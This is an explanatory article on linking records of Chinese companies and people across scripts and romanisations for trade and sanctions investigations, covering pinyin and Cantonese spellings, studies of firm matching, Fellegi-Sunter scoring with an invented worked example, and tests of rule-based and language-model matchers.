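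Wang Lei, who on paper owns the Hong Kong logistics company Fortune Global, might write his or her given name as 磊 (heaped stones), 雷 (thunder) or 蕾 (flower bud), among others. Hong Kong's company forms have a space for a director's name in Chinese. A name entered there rules out every Wang Lei who uses different characters, but many people share the same characters, such as 王磊.

The spelling of a person's name also varies by place. A director named 周林 would be Zhou Lin on mainland documents, Chow Lam or Chau Lam on many Hong Kong ones and Chou Lin in Taiwan. "Chau Lam" is also the Cantonese spelling of Qiulan's trade name, so a careless search could link him to the company on that alone. In Malaysia and Singapore, where many Chinese families came from Fujian, people with the surname 林 are usually called Lim. Word order can also cause confusion, because Chinese puts the surname first and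 English puts it last. Zhou and Lin are both common surnames, so "Lin Zhou" alone doesn't show which one is the surname.

She and colleagues measured the collapse in 65,241 Chinese physics papers, which contained 81,177 different author names in characters but only 68,601 in pinyin, or 15 per cent fewer. They then tried to work out which papers belonged to the same person, using shared co-authors, institutions, subject matter and citations as well as the name. They counted 106,411 people using the Chinese records and 99,222 using pinyin names and translated text. For 87 per cent of the people in the Chinese version, the pinyin version had exactly the same set of papers.

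Their accuracy check found a precision of 1.0 for characters and 0.953 for pinyin, where two of 43 merges were wrong. But both names in each of the 80 pairs checked had identical characters, so the sample could not include the false links that romanisation adds, such as one between people called 王伟 and 王威, who both become "Wang Wei" in pinyin. The 15 per cent collapse is therefore a better guide to the errors pinyin adds.

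The physicists also had long lists of co-authors, which company directors mostly lack. The nearest equivalents for a director are fellow directors, an address and a date of birth. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how much such details matter in a remote field, the identification of people in sources on the Mongol world. Chen and Zhang asked five AI models whether pairs of names referred to the same person. Five of the pairs were different people with identically written names. From the names alone, the models got none of the 25 answers right. With a sourced description of each person, they got 24 right and declined to answer the other. Five pairs is very few, and the models could hardly have told the people apart from identical names. More surprisingly, one small model correctly separated ten pairs from the descriptions alone, but wrongly merged them when Chen and Zhang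 added the names.

### Matching Chinese firms in practice

Economists have linked Chinese firms across databases for years, usually to study patents or exports, and their work is the best direct evidence on how well Chinese names match. Investigators cannot hope to do much better, because the economists were not looking for companies that wanted to hide.

He and colleagues matched patents filed in China between 1998 and 2009 to firms in the national survey of industrial enterprises, using names written in Chinese characters in both databases. The survey data contained 947,166 combinations of company number and name. They first made the names uniform. For instance, one firm from the city of Tianshui had the number 213 in its name, written in Chinese numerals in one database and in digits in the other. They then removed the legal form and looked for identical names. They also accepted a match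 when a patent owner's name began with a firm's whole name and then continued, since Chinese names put the larger organisation before its branch or factory.

The program produced 1,155,649 matches. Rules sorted most of them into true and false, and six students checked the remaining 122,897, which came down to 9,703 different pairs of names. About 74 per cent of the doubtful matches were true. In total, 1,113,588 matches were accepted as true, so the program's precision before checking was about 96 per cent. However, the reviewers used a generous standard, accepting a pair if one firm was part of the other or had succeeded it, or if they found no information to separate the two. An investigator who needs to know whether two records name the same legal entity would have rejected some of those pairs.

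He and colleagues matched only identical names because they estimated that matching similar ones would add little. In an earlier project on listed companies, only 3,098 of 191,325 true matches, or 1.6 per cent, had depended on looser matching. This estimate leaves out companies that changed their trade name altogether, which neither method would have caught.

Name changes complicated matching even for famous firms. The survey lists the telecoms company ZTE without "Shenzhen" in its name from 2004, but the new name appears on patents before 2004 and the old one on patents after. He et al. therefore accepted a match on any name a firm had used in any year.

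Matching is much harder when one database is in Latin letters. Eberhardt, Helmers and Yu (2016), in *What Can Explain the Chinese Patent Explosion?*, wanted to link the same industrial survey to a European patent database that lists Chinese firms in pinyin, in English translation or in a mixture of the two. They avoided translating names by using two commercial databases, Qin and Oriana, which had each company's name in Latin letters and the company number used in the survey. They joined the survey to these databases by number, then compared the Latin names with those in the patent database.

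The bridge covered 316,000 of the survey's 374,000 firms, or 84 per cent. One objection from He and colleagues was that the commercial data covered only about 23,000 Chinese firms. That applied to an earlier version of the work, and the later one drew on about 451,000. Their other objection, that the patent database may have translated a name that the commercial one spelled in pinyin, still stands because the shared number does not fix this. For chip cases, the 58,000 firms the bridge missed may matter more, because newly founded trading companies are the least likely to be in a commercial database.

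Matching company records is also difficult within China. Chinese customs and the industrial survey use different company identification numbers, so researchers match companies by name and then try telephone numbers and postcodes. Yu and Tian (2012), in *China’s Firm-Level Processing Trade*, call this matching "rather challenging". Egger, Rao and Papini (2021) wrote an algorithm that matches companies by name and address, and they warn that spelling and typing mistakes can cause errors even though both sources are Chinese.

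One field in American import records produces both false links and missed links. Importers must enter a code that they build from the foreign supplier's name and address. It consists of two letters for the country, three letters from each of the first two words of the name, up to four digits from the street address and three letters for the city. If the invented company were at number 88 on some Hangzhou street, its code would be CNHANQIU88HAN. If an invoice gave the name as "Qiulan Computing Technology", the importer would enter CNQIUCOM88HAN for the same supplier. If the invoice spaced the pinyin by syllable, the code would be CNHANZHO88HAN, which contains nothing from the trade name and would match any Hangzhou company at a number 88 that spaced its name the same way.

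Kamal and Monarch (2017), in *Identifying Foreign Suppliers in U.S. Import Data*, tested how well such a code could work if everyone followed the rules. They put the names and addresses of about 75,000 Chinese exporters from the 2005 industrial survey into pinyin and built a code for each. Only 63.4 per cent had a unique code, so about 27,000 exporters shared theirs with at least one other. Chinese company names often begin with the city, which the code repeats at the end, making part of it redundant. When they compared firms only within the same industry, an average of 95.7 per cent had a unique code.

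Yet the actual American records for 2005 contained about 173,000 codes for Chinese suppliers, more than twice the number of exporters in the survey. Some of the excess must come from small exporters that the survey left out. Some may come from manufacturers that sold through trading companies, since customs rules require importers to name the manufacturer. Kamal and Monarch also attribute some of the excess to importers who construct the code differently for the same supplier. In addition to different companies sharing a code, then, one company could have several.

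To repair the data for all countries, they merged codes that were at least 98 per cent similar, judged by the two-letter sequences they shared. This cut the number of suppliers in 2011 from 1,287,630 to 911,765. As a check, they looked at whether the merged codes had shared a customer the year before. About 30 per cent had, against 0.6 per cent of codes paired at random. This is good evidence that many of the merges were right, but it doesn't show what share were wrong, because a correctly merged supplier may have changed customers. Heise and Dam, in *Generating a Time-Consistent Manufacturer ID (MID) in Census Import Data*, found that comparing every code with every other took too long, and proposed comparing only codes that economic information suggests might belong together.

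*Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains* (Qi, Li and Guo, 2026), the most recent test, uses a language model to match company names across scripts. Its sample was 3,633 names from Legal Entity Identifier records in ten places, including mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. In 882 pairs, both names belonged to the same company, and 691 of those pairs were in two different scripts. One component searched for candidate pairs and a second, trained earlier, decided which to accept. Better training of the search component raised the share of true pairs it found from 54 to 77 per cent, and the number of cross-script pairs from 385 to 553. But the second component rejected 202 of the 208 newly found pairs, and the share of true pairs the system linked rose only from 32.5 to 33.3 per cent.

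About 95 per cent of the links the system made were correct, but that figure does not reflect the two-thirds it missed. The results are not specific to Chinese, since Thai names made up 350 of the 882 pairs. Software produced some of the Latin spellings, and the system worked from names without addresses. Qi and colleagues also deliberately left the second component unchanged, and retraining it might have recovered many of the missed pairs.

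### Evidence from other scripts

Banks have the same difficulty when they check customers against sanctions lists. A Turkish test isolates the effect of spelling. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, started from 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU sanctions lists and invented 12,200 bank customers. Of these, 1,200 represented listed people under six kinds of name, with 200 customers for each kind. A standard program for comparing spellings raised an alert whenever a customer's name scored at least 85 out of 100 for similarity to a listed name.

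| How the customer's name differed from the list | Found by comparing spellings | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 100% |
| An alias that was on the list | 100% | 100% |
| Different word order or a missing part | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

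Embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to names, giving similar lists to those it treats as alike. They helped more with Cyrillic names, probably because sanctions entries often included the names in their original script.

Huyut then had three language models review the alerts under a written bank policy. Excluding some flawed test cases, the models wrongly cleared between 1.6 and 2.2 per cent of the listed people whose own entry had raised an alert, and one model treated names with reordered words or typing errors as different names. This loss is small compared with the 31 per cent of Arabic-origin names that never raised an alert and so would not have reached any reviewer.

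With Chinese names too, standard matching handles typing errors well and different spelling conventions badly. It would probably match "Qiulan" to "Qiulna" but not to "Chau Lam". The percentages don't carry over, though. "Abdurrahman" and "Abd al-Rahman" share most of their consonants, while "Qiulan" and "Autumn Mist" share almost nothing, so matching could well score below 69 per cent on translated Chinese company names. It should do much better on pinyin names that differ only in their spacing. The Turkish test also used people's names, and people don't usually choose a new name for foreign customers.

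In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether two names belonged to the same person. They used 601 pairs from Wikidata, each made up of a person's usual name and an alias, birth name or pseudonym. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, recognised 35.1 per cent of the pairs in Latin letters when the question was in Marathi, but 8.5 per cent when the same names were in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. It almost never matched names belonging to different people. On a smaller set of names in Malayalam, another Indian script, it recognised 5.3 per cent of the pairs.

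Most of the model's errors came from a badly placed threshold between yes and no. Its internal scores ranked true pairs above false ones fairly well, and adding one fixed number to every score raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, from 52.5 to 87.9 per cent. A similar problem may explain why Qi and colleagues lost so many of their new pairs, though they did not establish the cause. A threshold that suits English names can be wrong for Chinese ones, and only testing on Chinese names can show whether it is. Gopal and colleagues used older and mostly small models, so their percentages are weak evidence of what the strongest current systems can do.

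They also tried converting the names to Latin letters automatically, which many matching programs do first. Depending on the method, this produced the spelling people actually use for only 0.8 to 4.5 per cent of names. Mainland Chinese names are easier to convert than the Indian ones, because pinyin is a national standard and software will usually produce the same "Qiulan" as the company. Hong Kong, Taiwanese and Malaysian names are no easier, and neither are names that somebody translated. Conversion also discards more information in Chinese, because Chinese characters distinguish words that sound the same, whereas Indian scripts write down sounds. The Indian results can't measure this extra loss.

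### Using characters and keeping every form

Matching on Chinese characters removes the homophone problem. A seller can ask a mainland buyer for its business licence, which has the company's registered name in characters and its code. Investigators outside the deal have to find the characters elsewhere, for instance in a Hong Kong filing, a Chinese tender or a Legal Entity Identifier record. They also need to find the characters for companies on the Entity List, which generally has names only in Latin letters.

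Names in Chinese characters must also be converted to a single script, simplified or traditional, and their legal forms should be removed. Even then, identical characters don't prove that two records refer to the same entity. The 81,177 physicists' names in the Chinese records belonged to an estimated 106,411 people, according to She and colleagues. When only one or two characters of a name remained after the legal form was removed, He and colleagues sent every match for manual checking unless the full names also agreed.

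When the other record has only Latin letters, the analyst should convert the Chinese characters to pinyin and compare, and never guess characters from pinyin. Some characters are read differently in surnames. For example, 仇 is normally "chou", but as a surname it is "Qiu". She et al. found ordinary conversion software unreliable on such characters and compiled their own list of readings. A pinyin match is a reason to look for the Chinese name and shouldn't count as identification until someone has found it.

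Keeping every known form of a name, with its source and date, helps analysts avoid missed links. Huyut's program found every customer who used an alias that was already on the sanctions list. Comparing different spellings can also narrow down the Chinese characters behind a name, because Cantonese distinguishes some sounds that Mandarin has merged. Hong Kong spellings would divide the six "qiu" characters into Chau, Yau and Kau, and the eight "lan" characters into Lam and Lan. Only 秋 followed by 蓝, 岚, 览, 揽 or 缆 fits both "Qiulan" and "Chau Lam", so an analyst who knows that both spellings belong to one company can reduce the 48 possible trade names to five.

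Every added form of a name also creates false links, and short forms create the most. "HQCT" could stand for many companies, so a match on it should count for far less than a match on twelve characters.

A registration number is the best key when both records have one, but it can still fail. He and colleagues found firms that had acquired a new number after a restructuring while keeping the same name and address. A company's file should therefore include its old numbers as well as its old names. Many records also lack a number. In their 2009 survey data, 142,963 of 448,741 entries had none. If a trade record reads "Qiulan Technology Co Ltd" and has no number, the analyst has to rely on the address and telephone number and decide how much weight to give each.

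## Scoring whether two records name the same company

An analyst who has no registration number can still compare the other fields in two records. A matching telephone number is stronger evidence than a matching city, because thousands of companies share a city but very few share a telephone number. Probabilistic record linkage expresses these differences as numerical weights. A program cleans the records, selects pairs worth comparing, compares them field by field and adds up the weights into a score. Based on the score, it links the pair, rejects it or passes it to a person.

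In an invented example, a trade record lists "Qiulan Technology Co Ltd" of Hangzhou and gives a telephone number. An analyst wants to find the company in a register that lists a million Chinese companies by romanized name.

### Cleaning the names

Cleaning puts the same information in the same form and place. The program removes punctuation, turns "Co., Ltd.", "Company Limited" and "Limited" into one abbreviation, and splits the name into its four parts. "Hangzhou Qiulan Technology Co., Ltd." and "QIULAN TECHNOLOGY (HANGZHOU) LIMITED" are quite different strings, but after cleaning they agree on every part. Winkler, in *Matching and Record Linkage*, a 1993 guide written at the US Census Bureau, calls the splitting the most crucial part of computer matching.

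Cleaning names and looking for identical ones is enough to match many ordinary companies. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), an economics study, linked business accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to a database of employers. Removing legal endings and looking for identical names linked about 64 per cent of the accounts. The other names were generic, abbreviated or transliterated differently, or belonged to subsidiaries that the database did not list separately. The researchers matched these using AI assistance and human checks. The accounts belonged to paying customers, who had no reason to obscure their names.

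### Choosing which pairs to compare

Checking 10,000 trade records against a million companies would take ten billion comparisons. Most programs therefore begin with candidate selection, or blocking, a quick test that picks the pairs to compare in detail. Winkler gives the example of two lists, each of 300,000 American businesses. Of the 90 billion possible pairs, only about 30 million share a postal code.

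Any true match that fails the quick first test is lost, because later steps compare only the pairs that pass. Winkler measured this loss on lists of companies that sold petroleum products. He kept a pair if it passed any one of several tests, and added the tests one at a time.

| Test added | True matches still lost |
|---|---|
| Same first four letters of the name and first three digits of the postal code | 45.5% |
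| Same full postal code and first six characters of the street | 15.1% |
| Same telephone number | 3.7% |
| Same first four letters of the longest part of the name and first three digits of the postal code | 1.3% |
| Same first ten letters of the name | 0.7% |

The last test brought in 16 more true matches and 4,363 more false candidates. Even the 0.7 per cent is optimistic, since Winkler measured it only on matches with fairly similar names and addresses. He set aside 8,510 other matches with a different name or address.

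The first test would do particularly badly on Chinese names. It would put every company whose name starts with "Hangzhou" in one huge group under "HANG", while a record that left out the city would go under "QIUL" and never be compared with its match. A better test for Chinese companies separates the trade name from the rest of the name and compares records that share it, and also compares records that share a telephone number or an address.

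### Three ways to compare two names

If a clerk types "Qiulna Computing" for "Qiulan Computing", an exact comparison will treat them as different names, so matching programs measure how similar the names are.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Qiulan" becomes "Qiulna" with two substitutions. To get a similarity between 0 and 1, a program can divide the distance by the length of the longer string and subtract the result from 1. The similarity here is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

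Jaro-Winkler similarity treats swapped letters more gently. Following the formula in Weisstein's *Jaro-Winkler Distance*, the program first counts the characters that the strings share in roughly the same position. For six-letter strings, "roughly" means no more than two places apart. All six letters of "Qiulan" qualify. Two of them are out of order, and the formula uses half that number, so t = 1. With c shared characters, the Jaro score is

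J = ⅓ × (c/length₁ + c/length₂ + (c − t)/c) = ⅓ × (6/6 + 6/6 + 5/6) = 0.944

Winkler's addition raises the score when the strings start with the same letters, because typists make more errors towards the end of a word. It adds 0.1 × p × (1 − J), where p is the number of identical opening letters, up to four. Here the strings share the opening letters "QIUL", so p = 4 and the final score is 0.944 + 0.4 × 0.056, or 0.967.

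Token comparison treats each name as a set of words and ignores their order. The two names contain three different words between them and share one, "Computing", so the simplest token score is 1/3. A common refinement gives rare words more weight, and since "Computing" is common, the score falls close to zero. Token comparison therefore fails on this typing error, though it would have scored the reordered name "Computing Qiulan" as a perfect match. *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (Winkler, 2006) describes hybrid methods that count two nearly identical words as shared.

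The letter-based measures have trouble of their own when the same trade name appears in other forms.

| Compared with "Qiulan" | Whose name it is | Edit similarity | Jaro-Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiulna | Same company, typing error | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Qiu Lan | Same company, extra space | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Chiulan | Same company, Wade-Giles spelling | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qiuhan | Different company | 0.83 | 0.92 |

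Edit distance scores the different company as a closer match than the typing error. Jaro-Winkler gets that comparison right but ranks the different company above the Wade-Giles spelling. No cut-off in either column accepts all three forms of Qiulan's name and rejects Qiuhan. English first names cause the same problem. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives "Robert" and "Roberta" a similarity of 0.97, but "Robert" and "Bob" only 0.50.

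Comparing whole names makes the problem worse. "Qiulan Computing Technology" and "Qiuhan Computing Technology" have a Jaro-Winkler similarity of 0.98 because 26 of their 27 characters match, and most of those characters are in words that thousands of companies use.

### Weighing each field

The standard way to combine the comparisons comes from Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage*, which two statisticians at Canada's national statistics office published in 1969. Each field needs two probabilities:

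- m is the chance that the field agrees when the two records really belong to the same company.
- u is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different companies.

Splink is free software from Britain's Ministry of Justice that applies the Fellegi-Sunter model. Real World Data Science (2023) reports that people use it to match companies as well as individuals. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes m as mainly a measure of data quality, which typing errors and changes of address lower, and u as a measure of coincidence, which common values raise.

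Agreement on a field multiplies the odds that the records match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally below 1. The match weight is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, so it is log₂(m/u) for agreement and log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) for disagreement. A program can add these weights instead of multiplying the factors, and each extra point of weight doubles the odds.

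Suppose that, in the invented search, the trade record and one register entry have the same trade name, city and industry word but different telephone numbers.

| Field | m | u | Result | Factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade name | 0.9 | 0.001 | agrees | 900 | +9.81 |
| City | 0.95 | 0.05 | agrees | 19 | +4.25 |
| Industry word | 0.8 | 0.1 | agrees | 8 | +3.00 |
| Telephone | 0.6 | 0.0001 | disagrees | 0.40 | −1.32 |
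| All four | | | | about 54,700 | +15.74 |

The different telephone number lowers the match score only slightly, because two records of the same company list different numbers 40 per cent of the time. Companies change numbers, and freight agents enter their own.

The same scheme can handle string similarity if a program sorts pairs of trade names into "identical", "similar" and "different", with an m and a u for each level. If 6 per cent of true matches and 0.2 per cent of other pairs are "similar", a name like "Qiulna" multiplies the odds of a match by 30, compared with 900 for an identical name.

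### From weight to probability

Evidence that multiplies the odds by 54,700 can still leave a match unlikely, because the starting odds are tiny. If one of the million companies in the register is the right one, the odds on any particular entry are 1 to 999,999 before any comparison. Multiplying by 54,700 gives odds of about 0.055 to 1, or a probability of about 5 per cent. In weights, the starting odds are −19.93 and the evidence is +15.74, for a total of −4.19. Splink's formula, 2^M/(1 + 2^M), where M is the total weight, converts this to the same 5 per cent.

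The probability is so low because accidental matches outnumber true ones. Among a million unrelated companies, about 1,000 share the trade name by accident. About 50 of those are also in Hangzhou, and about five of the 50 also use the same industry word. Nearly all five will have a different telephone number. The right company would produce this pattern about 27 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4). The expected number of true matches is therefore 0.27, compared with about five accidental ones.

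If the telephone numbers had agreed, the odds would have risen by a factor of 0.6/0.0001, or 6,000, instead of falling by more than half. They would then be about 820 to 1, a probability of 99.9 per cent. Agreement on one distinctive field is therefore enough to settle a match that three ordinary fields could only shortlist.

The calculation also assumes that the right company is in the register. If "Qiulan Technology" might be a Hong Kong company, the starting odds for every mainland entry should be lower.

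### Two thresholds and a pile for people

Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one become links, pairs below the lower one become non-links, and those in between become possible links, which a clerk reviews. With an upper threshold of 95 per cent and a lower one of 1 per cent, the pair with different telephone numbers would go to the clerk, who might look for the company's Chinese name or call the number.

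They also proved that no other rule based on the same comparisons and held to the same error limits leaves fewer pairs for people to check. The user sets two limits, one on how often the program may link records of different companies and one on how often it may reject pairs of records from the same company. The program ranks every possible pattern of agreement by m/u, from highest to lowest. It accepts patterns from the top until it reaches the limit on false links, and rejects patterns from the bottom until it reaches the limit on missed links. People check the pairs whose patterns fall in between.

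Those error limits are rates per pair of records, so a rate that looks low can still produce more false links than true ones in a search of a large register. A rule that links two records whenever trade name, city and industry word agree has a false-link rate of 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1, or five in a million. Applied to a register of a million companies, it makes about five false links for each trade record, and at most one true link.

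A better scoring method reduces the time people spend reviewing uncertain pairs. For the 1987 US Census of Agriculture, a program with improvised rules searched a mailing list for duplicates, and Winkler reports that clerks spent 14,000 hours on the uncertain pairs. In 1992 a program based on Fellegi and Sunter's model needed 6,500 hours of review, and the share of records identified as duplicates rose from 14.1 to 20.9 per cent. Part of the gain probably came from the newer program's better handling of typing errors rather than from the model.

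The thresholds should depend on how much harm each error would do. Fellegi and Sunter suggested setting them to minimise the expected loss from wrong decisions and from review. An enforcement agency looking for leads might tolerate a long review list, while a newspaper about to print a company's name needs a very high upper threshold and should still have somebody check the links above it.

### Finding m and u without known matches

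If an analyst has some pairs that are known to match, for instance because both records have the same registration number, m is the share of those pairs on which a field agrees. Often the analyst has no such pairs, but u is still easy to estimate. Two records drawn at random almost never belong to the same company, so the program draws random pairs and counts how often each field agrees. If 10,000 pairs in 10 million share a trade name, u for that field is 0.001. Splink's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* recommends drawing at least 10 million pairs for large datasets.

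Fellegi and Sunter showed that three independent fields are enough to estimate m without known matches. Three fields can agree or disagree in eight combinations, and we can count how common each one is. Because the eight shares add up to one, they give seven separate equations. The seven unknowns are three values of m, three of u, and the number of true matches. Fellegi and Sunter wrote out the solution.

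Splink estimates m by expectation-maximisation. It starts with guesses and uses them to give every candidate pair a probability of being a match. It then counts each probability as a fraction of a match and recalculates m. If the probabilities of 1,000 candidate pairs add up to 400, and the pairs whose telephone numbers agree account for 240 of that, the new m for telephone is 240/400, or 0.6. Splink repeats both steps with the new values until the numbers stop changing, which took 12 rounds in one pass of its tutorial.

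Candidate pairs selected because they agree on a field can't be used to estimate how much agreement on that field should count, since every pair agrees on it. Splink's tutorial therefore makes a second pass with a different selection rule. Splink estimates the starting odds that two records match from a few strict rules supplied by the user, such as an identical email address, and the user's guess at what share of true matches those rules find.

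The repeated calculation divides pairs into two groups, which may not be matches and non-matches. Winkler found that with names and addresses the program tended to separate pairs that shared an address from pairs that didn't, so it put husbands and wives together in the first group. Among companies, it could similarly group the many unrelated firms at one registered agent's address. In a 2006 survey, Winkler wrote that true matches should make up more than 5 per cent of the pairs used for estimation, and that in some business lists perhaps 40 to 60 per cent of true matches differ substantially in both name and address. The program will tend to treat such pairs as non-matches and so set m too high. Values of m learned from ordinary companies will also be too high for companies that are trying to avoid a match.

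### When the model's assumptions fail

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the fields are independent among true matches and also among false ones. Chinese company names violate this condition because they usually contain the place and the industry. Suppose the trade record had read "Hangzhou Qiulan Technology", and the program scored the city once from the name and again from the address. The second agreement would multiply the odds by 19 again and raise the probability from 5 to 51 per cent. But nearly every company with Hangzhou in its name has a Hangzhou address, so the address should have added almost nothing. The same error occurs if an analyst searches only the 50,000 companies in Hangzhou, sets the starting odds at 1 in 50,000, and still adds the weight for city.

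The trade name can be correlated with the city too. A company named after West Lake, Hangzhou's best-known sight, is much more likely than average to be in Hangzhou. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns that correlation is particularly harmful when it affects all the columns, and says that Splink isn't designed for a table with only a company name.

Related companies are a more serious problem for diversion cases. Suppose Hangzhou Qiulan Computing Technology has a sister company, Hangzhou Qiulan Information Technology, in the same office with the same telephone number. Both agree with the trade record on all four fields, so both score 99.9 per cent, although at most one of them is the company in the record. The model set the chance of two different companies sharing a telephone number at one in ten thousand, but sharing one is normal for sister companies. A rule can limit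 each trade record to one company, but with tied scores the program would have to pick arbitrarily, which matters a great deal if only the first company is on the Entity List.

Agreement on a rare trade name should also count for more than agreement on a common one. The u of 0.001 is an average over all names. If only 20 companies in the million used the name Qiulan, u would be 0.00002, and the same pattern of agreement, including the telephone mismatch, would give a match probability of 73 per cent. If 5,000 used a stock name such as Hongda ("grand and flourishing"), the probability would be about 1 per cent. Fellegi and Sunter built this adjustment into their formulas, and Splink offers it as an option. The counts should come from the whole register. Winkler points out that finding "George Jones, Inc" once in each of two small lists doesn't show that the city has only one company of that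 name. Likewise, a purchased set of 2,000 trade records can't show that "Qiulan" is rare.

Fellegi and Sunter's formulas give a missing field a weight of zero. If the trade record had no telephone number, the probability in the example would be about 12 per cent, far lower than if the numbers matched. A program that counted the blank as a disagreement would give 5 per cent. The zero weight is right only if true matches are as likely as other pairs to have a blank, and that assumption fails when a buyer deliberately leaves the number out.

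Some records contain too little information to link at all. Splink can find these by comparing each record with itself. The trade record without its telephone number would score 12 per cent against an exact copy of itself, so no entry in the register could match it above a 95 per cent threshold. An analyst who knows this can stop adjusting the program and look for another document.

### What learned matchers change

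A learned matcher takes its weights from pairs of records that people have already judged. OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources, long used one in its daily work. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It has 18 features, including several measures of name similarity and comparisons of dates and identifiers. Because the program learns all the weights together, it can avoid counting the same evidence twice when two features overlap. OpenSanctions set its threshold at 0.15, low enough to catch nearly every possible match and leave analysts to remove the false ones.

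Learning doesn't solve the problem of common names. The formula gave a score of 0.98 to two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, although they have different national identity numbers and different fathers.

Language models can help select candidate matches as well as score them. *EnsembleLink* (2026) finds candidates using embeddings, which can match "NYC" to "New York City" although they share few letters, and adds those from a search on the text itself. A second model then reads the two records together and gives the pair a relevance score from 0 to 1. For freely translated names, a larger model can choose among the best candidates, using what it learned in training. None of this needs labelled pairs. Other systems use a language model only to label sample pairs, then use the labels to train a matcher that takes less compute. That matcher will inherit any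 systematic mistakes in the labels.

This approach could help with "Autumn Mist" and "Qiulan", but its decisions are harder to explain. With Fellegi and Sunter's model, an analyst can show that the trade name contributed 9.81 points and the city 4.25, and anyone who disputes the city can subtract its points. The models that Smith and colleagues tested returned a decision and a short written reason, but a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. If the model connected two names because of something in its training data, the analyst may have no document to cite.

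Scores from language models are also hard to read as probabilities. If scores are well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the pairs scored at 90 per cent are true matches. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) notes that such models have been overconfident in other language tasks. In tests on RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, it found that adjusting the scores afterwards can bring them closer to the actual match rates. Fellegi and Sunter's probabilities can be badly calibrated too, as the double-counted city shows, but an analyst can find and correct the faulty weight.

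Calibration on one set of pairs doesn't carry over to another with a different share of true matches. In Smith and colleagues' data, 76.9 per cent of the pairs were true matches, because a search for similar records had removed the obvious non-matches. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated on that data and gives a pair a 99 per cent probability of matching. The odds of a match were 3.3 to 1 before the system compared the two records, so the evidence in that pair multiplied them by only about 30. If one in 1,000 candidate pairs were a true match, the same evidence would give a probability of about 3 per cent.

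An instruction in the prompt can have the same effect as the starting odds. In their standard prompt, Smith and colleagues told the models to look for contradictions, ignore missing fields, and answer "same entity" unless they found proof of a difference. That is reasonable when three pairs in four match. In the invented register, however, about 100 unrelated companies would share Qiulan's trade name and industry word by chance. A trade record that contains only a name contradicts none of them, so a model that followed the instruction would link it to all 100.

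The two kinds of matcher also make different mistakes. OpenSanctions' formula too often matched records of different people or companies. The language models, all from 2025 or earlier, more often missed true matches written in different scripts or rejected a match because a date was off by one day. An analyst with limited review time could run both and start with the pairs on which they disagree.

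## How often matching systems err

To measure how often matching software is wrong, testers need pairs of records for which they already know whether both refer to the same entity. The largest public collection is OpenSanctions Pairs, by Smith and colleagues, with 755,540 labelled pairs from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. OpenSanctions analysts made most of the labels by comparing the records side by side.

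### The OpenSanctions test

Smith and colleagues used samples of these pairs to test nine language models and OpenSanctions' rule matcher, the logistic regression with 18 features. The rule matcher had 84.5 per cent precision and 99.4 per cent recall. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best overall, with 98.8 per cent precision and 99.1 per cent recall.

Part of the gap comes from the rule matcher's deliberately low threshold of 0.15. At that threshold it accepted about 62 per cent of the pairs that analysts had judged to be different. A higher threshold would have raised precision and lowered recall, but Smith and colleagues report results only for 0.15.

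The mix of pairs also raises both systems' scores, because 76.9 per cent of the pairs were true matches. A program that labelled every pair a match would have a precision of 76.9 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number and falls sharply if either is low, would be 87.0 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent for the rule matcher.

A third of the pairs, 254,242 in all, were labelled as matches automatically. When analysts merge two records of the same politician, the database also merges the attached records that link each of them to the same office. Smith and colleagues point out that these pairs raise every system's score without changing the ranking. If the rule matcher and GPT-4o got all of them right, leaving them out would lower the rule matcher's precision to about 75 per cent and GPT-4o's to about 98 per cent.

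Companies and other organisations account for 175,311 pairs, and only about half of those are true matches. Smith and colleagues give one score for all types of record, so the published results don't show how well either system does on companies alone.

The recall figures cover only the true pairs that candidate selection found. If two records of one company had no searchable detail in common, no analyst saw them together, and a system that would have missed the match has the same measured recall. The test also includes little Chinese text. Only 0.40 per cent of the entity names are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script, which would be about 80 records in a sample of 10,000 pairs. The test did not cover deliberate evasion.

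OpenSanctions has since added language models to its own work. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* describes a process in which a conventional program still finds the candidate pairs. One model then decides whether the records match, and a second, told to act as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons to doubt that decision. If the models disagree, the pair goes to a person. In one case, two records of a mainland Chinese politician had the same name in Chinese characters, birth month and ethnicity. The second model flagged the pair because one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in Gansu's. In another case, the old scoring gave 0.97 to a pair of Austrian council deputies from two different villages, Schlins and Schruns.

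The models also make odd mistakes, such as rating it unlikely that a defence minister could later become prime minister. OpenSanctions gives no error rates for the new arrangement. The arrangement's two successes depended on biographical text and job descriptions, and customs records for trading companies seldom contain such details.

### The Federal Reserve test

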